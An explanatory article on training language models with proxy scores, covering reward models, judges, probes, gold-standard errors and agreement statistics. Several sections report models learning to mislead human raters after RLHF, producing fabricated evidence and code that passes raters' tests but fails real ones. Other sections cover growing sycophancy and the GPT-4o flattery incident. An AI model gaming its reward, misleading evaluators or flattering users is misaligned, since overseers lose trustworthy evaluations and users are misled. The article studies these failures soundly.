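# Training AI systems on learned proxy scores: when the scores can be trusted and how their errors spread

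## What a proxy score is and how it enters training

A proxy score is an automated or learned score that stands in for a property that is expensive or hard to measure. Reinforcement learning trains a language model by making its better-graded outputs more likely, so every output needs a grade. A skilled person takes minutes or hours to judge properties such as honesty, helpfulness or research quality, so developers use proxy scores instead. Training on a proxy score usually raises the score, but whether it also improves the property depends on where the score is wrong and how those errors affect what the model learns.

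Suppose a lab wants a model to answer honestly, meaning that it states what it has good grounds to believe and admits when it doesn't know. Experts can check an answer, but each check involves looking things up, so the lab pays for 500 checks, while training will generate several million answers. The lab builds an automated honesty score, finds that it mostly agrees with the experts on the 500 answers they checked, and trains the model on it. The average score climbs from 0.70 to 0.85, and the lab wants to announce that its model has become more honest.

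S is the proxy score of an answer, and Y is its gold-standard label, the more trusted and more expensive measurement (here the experts' verdict). The proxy error is e = S − Y, with both on a common scale. For example, if the experts give an answer 0.4 and the automated score is 0.9, the error is 0.5. The 500 answers with both scores form the validation sample. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a distribution over outputs for each prompt.

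In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) faced much the same problem as this hypothetical lab. Working at Goodfire, an interpretability company, they wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to make fewer false factual claims. Their trusted grader was itself an AI model, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They estimated that using it to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,064. The proxy they built graded the same steps for roughly $3,818.

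### Four kinds of proxy

The usual proxy for helpfulness is a reward model, a model trained on preference comparisons to give an output a numerical score. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of the data. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, longer response. A reward model fitted to many such pairs could learn to reward correctness, length or the caveat, because the label records only which response the annotator preferred.

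An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade outputs. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, reproduces a well-known judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard their order and length. The judge's verdict is a proxy for the overall quality of a chat answer. How closely such verdicts match human ones has to be tested empirically.

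When a task has a checkable result, developers use a verifier, such as an answer matcher or a test suite, to pass or fail each output. Verifiers normally serve as a proxy for correctness, but researchers have also used them for honesty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports runs in which a small Qwen model trains on 80,000 logic puzzles and can either answer or abstain. The penalty for a wrong answer is fixed within each run and ranges from 0 to 20 across runs. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 95% for a penalty of 20. The verifier detects only whether the model abstained or matched the answer key, so a model could satisfy it completely and still mislead people on questions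 that have no key.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. In work by Prasad and colleagues, Gemini extracted the factual claims from long answers and labeled each one as supported or hallucinated, and a probe learned to reproduce those labels from Gemma's activations. Two more probes graded Gemma's attempts to retract or correct a claim. With 256 attempts to choose from, selecting by probe score beat selecting by Gemma's written ratings of its own attempts by nearly 15 percentage points. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) similarly bases a training reward on internal signals that earlier researchers had used to detect falsehoods or steer away from them.

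### How a score changes a model

The reward model needs training of its own before it can score anything. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss that training minimizes is

loss = −log σ(S(x, y⁺) − S(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

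The e in the definition of σ is the base of natural logarithms. The function σ turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives the observed preference an 88% probability and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the reward model currently orders wrongly.

The simplest way to use a finished score is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

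y\* = the yᵢ among y₁, …, yₙ with the largest S(x, yᵢ)

As Lambert stresses, picking the highest-scoring of several answers doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning the model on the picked answers does change it, and is called rejection sampling. The distinction matters when reading results. Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but that figure includes steps that run while the model answers: probes flag doubtful claims, the model gets a chance to repair them, and the pipeline keeps the best of 32 attempts. Without these steps, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original.

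Policy-gradient methods change the weights directly. The policy generates an output, the proxy scores it, and the weights θ move by

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. The multiplier A, called the advantage, is positive when the output scored better than expected and negative when it scored worse. The score affects the update only through A, so a point of error in S has the same effect on the update as a point of real honesty.

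"Better than expected" needs a definition, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, supplies one by comparing outputs with their siblings. The policy writes G answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S₁, …, S_G)) / std(S₁, …, S_G)

With eight answers and a pass-or-fail verifier, each passing answer has an advantage of 1 if four pass, but about 2.6 if only one passes, so a lone success on a hard prompt is reinforced much more strongly. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a failure that *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes for problems that the model always gets wrong. Subtracting the mean score also cancels any error that inflates the scores of all the answers to a prompt equally, so only errors that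 differ between answers to the same prompt affect the weights.

Most training from human preferences adds a brake. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy, π_ref, and the KL penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the score:

reward = S(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own outputs

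Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty remains standard in preference training as of 2026, according to Lambert, although many developers of reasoning models switch it off.

The penalty limits the influence of proxy errors but doesn't remove it. Under the policy that best satisfies the penalized objective, each output's probability is its starting probability times exp(S/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here S is the proxy score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two outputs are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the proxy overscores one of them by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the overscored output ends up about seven times as likely as the other.

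Direct preference optimization (DPO) works backward from that same solution. If the best policy follows from the score, then the score also follows from the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals β times the log of how much more likely the output has become. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

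DPO still depends on a proxy, even though nothing scores outputs during training, because someone or something has to decide which output in each pair is y⁺. In most of the popular datasets, Lambert writes, a frontier model makes that choice, so its errors are in the data before training starts. The loss also controls only the gap between the two outputs. In practice both often become less likely, the rejected one more so, and Lambert notes that the effect on outputs outside the dataset isn't well understood.

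### Ranking, reporting and training

People use the same score for three different jobs, and an error that is harmless in one can be fatal in another.

To rank finished models, a score only has to put them in the right order. If the honesty score gives model A 0.80 and model B 0.70, and overstates both by 0.10, then A is still the more honest of the two. The ranking can be wrong when the errors differ between the models, for example because confident phrasing raises the score and A phrases its answers more confidently.

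Reporting a level ("this model is honest 80% of the time") requires a more accurate proxy than ranking does, because the uniform 0.10 error that left the ranking intact makes the reported level false. Some proxies can't provide a level on their own. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the data equally well if 5 is added to every score. A reward model's output of 3.2 therefore can't be read as a level until someone anchors the scale against gold-standard labels.

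Both of these jobs apply the score to existing outputs without changing them, whereas training changes the outputs being scored. Each update shifts the policy, and so the next batch of outputs, toward whatever scored well. Some outputs score well because they are good, and others because their scores have a large positive error. A flaw that affected one answer in a thousand when the lab validated its score can become common because the score rewards it. Lambert calls the reward in preference training a proxy objective for this reason, and describes runs in which the reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted peaks and then declines.

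### The argument from score to property

A lab that trains on a proxy and then claims an improvement in the property relies on an argument of this form:

1. The gold standard measures the property.
2. The proxy agrees with the gold standard on a validation sample.
3. The remaining errors do not steer training.
4. The agreement persists as the model changes.

Therefore, raising the proxy score raises the property.

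The 500 expert checks in the opening example measure how often the score agrees with the experts on a validation sample, and little else. Suppose the score matches the experts on 450 answers. If the other 50 have nothing in common, they act mostly as noise in training. But if 40 of them are fluent, confident answers that the score rates too highly, they consistently push the model toward writing such answers. The agreement rate is 90% in both cases. The checks also can't show whether the experts themselves catch well-written falsehoods, or whether the score will still match their verdicts on the kind of answer the model writes after a month of training.

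Prasad and colleagues offer some evidence on each point, though their gold standard is the weakest part. They evaluated the trained model with the same prompts and tools that had labeled the probes' training data, so neither step would catch a mistake that Gemini makes consistently. They relied on manual audits to find such mistakes. For agreement, the probe that classifies claims reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, meaning it ranks a random hallucinated claim above a random supported one 94% of the time.

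Training barely changed the number of factual claims per answer, which was 63.6 before and 63.4 after. This rules out the most obvious way for an error to steer training in this setup, which is for the model to hallucinate less by making fewer claims. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts that weren't measured.

They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to keep the agreement from eroding, so that the policy couldn't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. When they later ran the same probes on the trained policy's activations, the rate of successful repairs barely changed, in a test with a single training seed. They conclude that over the 360 steps of training, learning the intended behavior was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they say further optimization could reverse this.

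## The gold standard and its own errors

The first premise of the argument from score to property is that the gold standard measures the property. But its labels are also measurements, and they contain errors. If the experts in the honesty example miss a well-written falsehood and the automated score misses it too, that answer counts as a success for the score in the validation sample.

### Common gold standards

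The usual gold standards differ in price, in how consistent their labels are, and in how far they sit from the property itself.

| Gold standard | Cost per label | Reliability | Distance from the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment without a time limit | High: minutes to hours of skilled work | Usually good, better when several experts vote | Short, if experts can check the output |
| Crowd ratings | A few dollars | Moderate, and poor on questions of value | Longer: raters judge what looks right in a few minutes |
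| User feedback | Almost nothing | Noisy for one click, stable across millions | Long: users record what they liked |
| Later outcomes | High, mainly in waiting time | Noisy, because luck and other causes intervene | Short for usefulness, longer for honesty |
| A larger model's scores | Low, though considerable at training scale | Nearly perfect when the same model rescores an output | Unknown until people check the model |

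Time limits greatly affect human judgment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to check a model's answers to two-option reading-comprehension questions. The raters had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, judging each of three million training answers once would cost between $4.5 million and $9 million. The raters misjudged more than 40% of the original model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Three to five people working without a time limit had produced the answer key. Both the key and the ratings are human judgment, so readers can infer little about the quality of a gold standard from the label "human-rated".

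Raters can correct a first impression of advice once they see how it turned out. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the consequences of a model's advice and collects feedback on the advice in light of them. *RLHS* (2025) tested the method with 200 online participants and ten shopping scenarios, comparing buyers' immediate ratings with their ratings in hindsight. The model trained on immediate feedback got marginally higher ratings at first, but its ratings then fell significantly, and the model trained on hindsight feedback was rated higher. Shopping suits this approach because buyers soon learn whether a purchase was good. Advice about a career or a medical condition may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

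### Letting a larger model play the human

Many controlled studies of proxy training define Y as the scores of a large reward model or a capable LLM and use no human labels. Researchers label a limited set of outputs with this model, train a smaller proxy on those labels, and optimize a policy against the proxy. Throughout the policy's training, they score its outputs with both the proxy and the model that defines Y.

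Using a larger model as the gold standard gives researchers an unlimited supply of gold labels. Human raters might label a few hundred outputs at two or three points in training, while the larger model can label every output at every point. Researchers can then compute the proxy error exactly and see when the proxy score diverges from the gold score. They can also repeat the experiment with ten times as many labels, or add a known amount of noise to the labels.

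The design can't show whether the gold model measures the property. Suppose the gold model overrates long answers. The proxy learns the same preference from the gold labels, the policy learns to pad its answers, and both scores rise. The experiment then shows no overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold-standard score stalls or falls, even though a person reading the answers might find them worse. Simulated studies therefore tend to understate the damage when the two models share a bias. A policy can also learn to mislead the gold-standard judge, with the same effect on both scores.

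Developers make a similar substitution outside the laboratory when they train on AI preferences instead of human ones. Liu and colleagues note, however, that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. Checking the AI preferences takes some human labels, though far fewer than training on human preferences would. *RLHS*, for example, includes a separate human study of how well its AI feedback matched human feedback.

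### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently two raters, or one rater on two different days, give the same output the same label. Validity is whether the labels capture the property they are supposed to measure. Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake, though people often treat their agreement as evidence of validity.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer also wanted emotional support or practical steps. This annotator gives the same ratings every time, so a consistency check misses the problem. Detecting it requires other methods, such as asking annotators how they interpret the criterion or testing whether an item works differently across groups of people.

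Annotators' ratings can also simply be unreliable. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later, because they had no stable opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when annotators rate political neutrality or harmfulness, but they expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Using two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A lab's choice of which annotators to keep can therefore change the gold standard considerably. The reversals don't show which verdict was right, since the remaining annotators may be consistently wrong.

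AI assistance can produce this kind of wrong agreement by giving raters the same misleading advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a user had preferred reply A to reply B. Three raters working alone all chose A, each with 50% confidence. The raters who saw AI assistance all chose B, some with 100% confidence. The assistance had praised B's "thoughtful concluding paragraph" and called A's closing questions out of place. The example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often assistance misleads raters.

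### How noisy labels lower a correlation

Unreliable labels make a proxy look worse than it is, and a standard formula corrects for this. Write a gold-standard label as Y = T + u. Here T is the average rating that an output would get from an endless supply of similar raters, and u is the random error of the particular rating. The reliability ρ is the share of the variance in Y that comes from T:

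ρ = Var(T) / Var(Y)

If u is unrelated to the proxy score S, the random error spreads out the labels without making them track S any better or worse. The correlation r therefore shrinks by a factor of √ρ:

r(S, Y) = r(S, T) · √ρ, so r(S, T) = r(S, Y) / √ρ

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Suppose the automated honesty score correlates at 0.60 with the experts' labels, and those labels have a reliability of 0.64. With error-free labels, the correlation would be 0.60/√0.64 = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Even a perfect score would correlate at only 0.80 with these labels. Averaging labels from three equally reliable experts per answer would raise the reliability to about 0.84 and the observed correlation to about 0.69, without changing the proxy.

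Researchers can estimate ρ by having two similar raters label the same outputs, because the correlation between their labels equals the reliability of one rating. For categorical labels, they can use related agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha. The formula corrects for noise in the gold standard but not for noise in the proxy score. Labs usually want this, because they train on the proxy score with all its noise.

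Wen and colleagues report numbers that can also be used to estimate validity. Their raters judged whether computer programs were correct, and two raters' judgments correlated at 0.63. The training proxy, which accepted a program if it passed two very simple tests, correlated with the human judgments at 0.59. Actual correctness, measured by a full test suite, correlated with them at only 0.49. Dividing by √0.63 estimates the correlations with the average of an unlimited number of raters, which are 0.74 for the proxy and 0.62 for correctness. So the proxy matched the raters' judgments fairly well, and most of the error came from the raters misjudging correctness.

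The correction for label noise fails when the proxy and the raters make the same systematic error. Suppose the raters' average verdict is T = 0.8Q + 0.6L, where Q is quality, L is length, and the two are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A proxy that measures only length has a correlation of 0.60 with T, which falls to 0.48 when measured against labels with a reliability of 0.64. The correction brings the figure back to 0.60, which makes the proxy look decent even though its correlation with quality is zero.

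### When several labels are defensible

Some outputs have no single right label, but attenuation assumes that every output has one and that raters scatter around it. If an answer leaves out a relevant caveat, one expert could reasonably call it honest and another could call it misleading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may find more than one label reasonable.

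Most rating tasks make raters pick a single label. A rater who finds two labels acceptable must still choose one, and an LLM judge may choose the other. Suppose that experts consider only one label defensible for 60 of 100 answers, and either label defensible for the other 40. Judge A gives a defensible label every time, but on the 40 open cases it chooses "honest" where the human raters chose "misleading", so it agrees with them on 60% of the answers. Judge B gets 12 of the 60 clear cases wrong but matches the raters on all 40 open cases, so its agreement is 88%. A lab that selects the judge with the higher agreement would choose judge B, even though it makes 12 errors and judge A makes none.

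As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every label they consider reasonable and validating the judge against those sets. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the proposed method. The proposed method requires more work from raters and still relies on them to recognize which labels are defensible.

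### Can training make human raters worse?

The raters' errors might also grow as a model trains. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. They trained a Llama 2 model on the reading questions, using one reward model built for the task and another built from general chat preferences. They also trained a coding model on programming problems, with the two simple tests as its reward. For 250 questions per dataset, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had written each one.

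| Training setup | Change in human approval | Rater error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty doesn't explain the rise. Rater laziness doesn't explain it either, since the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). On the reading task, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's version passed every test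 the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, while the original model's version passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The reward models for the reading task never saw the story that the questions were about. The policy saw only a short opening piece, which didn't contain enough information to determine the answer for about 86–88% of the questions. As a result, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding right. For the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full story and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near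 chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. In the programming task, the truncation was milder and affected roughly a third of the problems.

The original team replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common outside the richest labs, and say they withheld the story on purpose because real raters can't check long documents in the time they have. The defense has some force, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the text from the model answering the questions. The human results still show that the same raters can become much less accurate when the outputs change, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this, or of how large the effect would be.

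A separate experiment is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating afterwards, a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace tasks, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper measures became more frequent. The increases were smaller on questions of political neutrality, ranging from 4.1% for paltering (misleading people with true statements) to 9.8% for weasel words. The training succeeded if satisfaction is the gold standard, but it made the models worse if the standard is truthfulness.

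### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in production, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI described a closely related failure in spring 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

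According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

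Adding a useful signal can make training favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15. With equal weights, it scores 0.05 lower, and training starts to favor the flattering answer.

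Offline evaluations before launch, which ran the model on fixed datasets, were generally positive, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In the A/B tests, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. These tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used, so their agreement with that signal was weak evidence that the model had improved. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model.

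The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior fell short of its expectations and had changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which would move the gold standard closer to later outcomes. In the second post, OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over proxy measurements or testers' qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

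## Measuring agreement with the gold standard

Once a lab has chosen a gold standard, it can test the second premise, that the proxy agrees with the gold standard on a validation sample. Labs often summarize this agreement as one percentage, like the 90% in the opening example. But a judge that can't tell honest answers from dishonest ones can reach the same percentage if most answers are honest.

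### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of experts each label 500 answers as honest or dishonest, with these results:

| | Experts: honest | Experts: dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: honest | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Judge: dishonest | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the gold standard, (380 + 70)/500 = 90%. Sensitivity is the share of honest answers that the judge accepts, 380/400 = 95%. Specificity is the share of dishonest answers that it rejects, 70/100 = 70%. The low specificity matters because training would reinforce the 30 dishonest answers that the judge accepted.

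Youden's index combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65

A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with honesty has J = 0. Cohen's kappa instead adjusts the accuracy for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement that the judge and the experts would have if they kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random. The judge calls 82% of the answers honest and the experts call 80% honest, so p_e = 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.692. Kappa is therefore 0.208/0.308, or about 0.68.

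Now suppose that 95% of the answers are honest and a judge labels every answer "honest". Its accuracy is 95%, but its specificity is zero, so J = 0. Chance agreement is also 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so κ = 0. The judge from the table, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, would have an accuracy of only about 94% on these answers, so a lab that selected by accuracy would choose the judge that never catches a dishonest answer.

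The share of honest answers affects kappa too. For the judge from the table, kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.50 when honest answers rise from 80% to 95% of the sample, while J stays at 0.65. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, when the purpose is to compare models. If a model is honest at a true rate h, the rate that the judge reports is

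measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J · h

If two models are honest 80% and 70% of the time, the judge from the table would report 82% and 75.5%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 6.5. A judge with J = 0 would show no gap. The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, which fails if one of them writes more convincing falsehoods.

### Scores, rankings and probabilities

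Many proxies give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and many gold standards come from more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha covers both cases:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The disagreement between two category labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, while for numerical ratings it is usually the squared difference. Alpha can be computed for any number of raters, even when some labels are missing.

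Spearman's rank correlation ρ compares only how the experts and the judge order the outputs. Suppose the experts rate four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is identical, so ρ = 1, but alpha is only 0.71 because the judge rates every answer one point too low. A lab can therefore use this judge to rank outputs, but not to report their absolute scores.

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so researchers usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Without ties, this is equivalent to Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Both outputs in a pair should answer the same prompt. Otherwise a proxy can order most pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts, which doesn't help GRPO because it compares only answers to the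 same prompt.

Calibration applies to proxies that give probabilities. A judge is calibrated if, among the answers that it calls 90% likely to be honest, about 90% are honest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a paper by Li (2026), uses three measures of this:

- The Brier score is the average of (p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the answer is honest and 0 if it isn't.
- The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log of the probability that the judge gave to the true label, which punishes confident mistakes severely.
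- The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

If a judge assigns each of 100 answers a 90% probability of being honest and 80 of them are, its calibration error is 10 points and its Brier score is 0.17. Assigning 80% instead would reduce the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.16, without changing the accuracy.

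Choosing judges for accuracy can give a different set than choosing them for calibration. Li combined the verdicts of 174 reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark described below, and calibrated the result on half of the labeled data. Keeping all 174 gave a lower, and so better, negative log-likelihood (0.006) than keeping only the five most accurate (0.013). Weak judges can help because their disagreement can mark a hard case. A judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is also as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since its votes can be reversed, but this requires enough gold labels to learn which judges to reverse.

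### Comparing the judge with a person

None of these statistics has a universal passing mark. A kappa of 0.68 is impressive if two experts agree with each other at 0.70, and poor if they agree at 0.95. Accuracy against a majority vote has the same problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual annotators also disagree with the majority, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score, and the ceiling varies by task.

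The natural comparison is therefore between the judge and a human annotator. But the annotator has an unfair advantage if the majority vote includes their own label. Leaving that label out of the vote removes the advantage, because the judge and the annotator are then both compared with the remaining annotators.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It has six steps:

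1. At least three people and the LLM label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher holds out one annotator and calculates, for each item, how closely the LLM and the held-out annotator each match the remaining people. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. The researcher finds the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the annotator (ρ_LLM), and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM (ρ_human). Ties count toward both.
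4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_LLM > ρ_human − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the LLM being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for running several tests.
6. If the LLM wins against at least half of the annotators, it passes.

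The choice of margin, ε, can decide whether the LLM passes. Suppose the LLM matches the other experts better than the held-out expert does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so ρ_LLM is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85. With ε = 0.2 the test statistic is −2.5, and the LLM passes easily. With ε = 0.1 it is −0.8, which isn't significant. An LLM can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the expert, so passing means only that it is good enough for its price.

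Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with models from 2024 and found that raw accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model passed. GPT-4o matched the majority vote only 38% of the time when naming the relationship between two words, but it passed because two human annotators agreed only 33% of the time. On comparisons of chat answers from MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time and beat none of the three experts, even with the more generous margin. Those comparisons had only about two annotators each, so the failure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than an expert. Results also varied within a task. All the tested models that could read images passed at judging the color of skin lesions, but they struggled with shape.

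The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues' version removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the LLM's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%. They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video, and 35.3% of the 201 judge-dataset pairs passed. With the best of several prompting techniques for each judge, 47.3% passed, though this gives each judge several chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test. An LLM can pass while disagreeing systematically with a minority of the annotators. Where that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators.

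### Validating a judge of harmful advice

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used one LLM judge to train models and another to evaluate them. They trained 11 models with GRPO in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot giving advice on risky behavior, and political questions. The reward judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied a user would be. Half of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics. The evaluation judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how far each response encouraged the harmful choice or agreed with the user's politics.

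To validate the evaluation judge, the three authors rated 50 responses from each setting without knowing the judge's score or which model had written the response. The sample favored responses from late in training, so it is more relevant to how the models behaved by the end. They then held out each author in turn and compared that author's ratings and the judge's scores with the average of the other two authors' ratings.

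| Setting | α, held-out person | α, judge | ρ, held-out person | ρ, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 responses | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| Advice on risky behavior | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.849 |

Overall, the judge is almost as close to the human consensus as a person is. But the top row combines all the settings, and in the advice setting the judge's alpha is 0.156 below the human figure. Its rank correlation there is higher than the human one, so the problem is that it rates too low. Its average rating was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the annotators. Pooling the settings also inflates both alphas, because it widens the range of ratings and so increases D_e.

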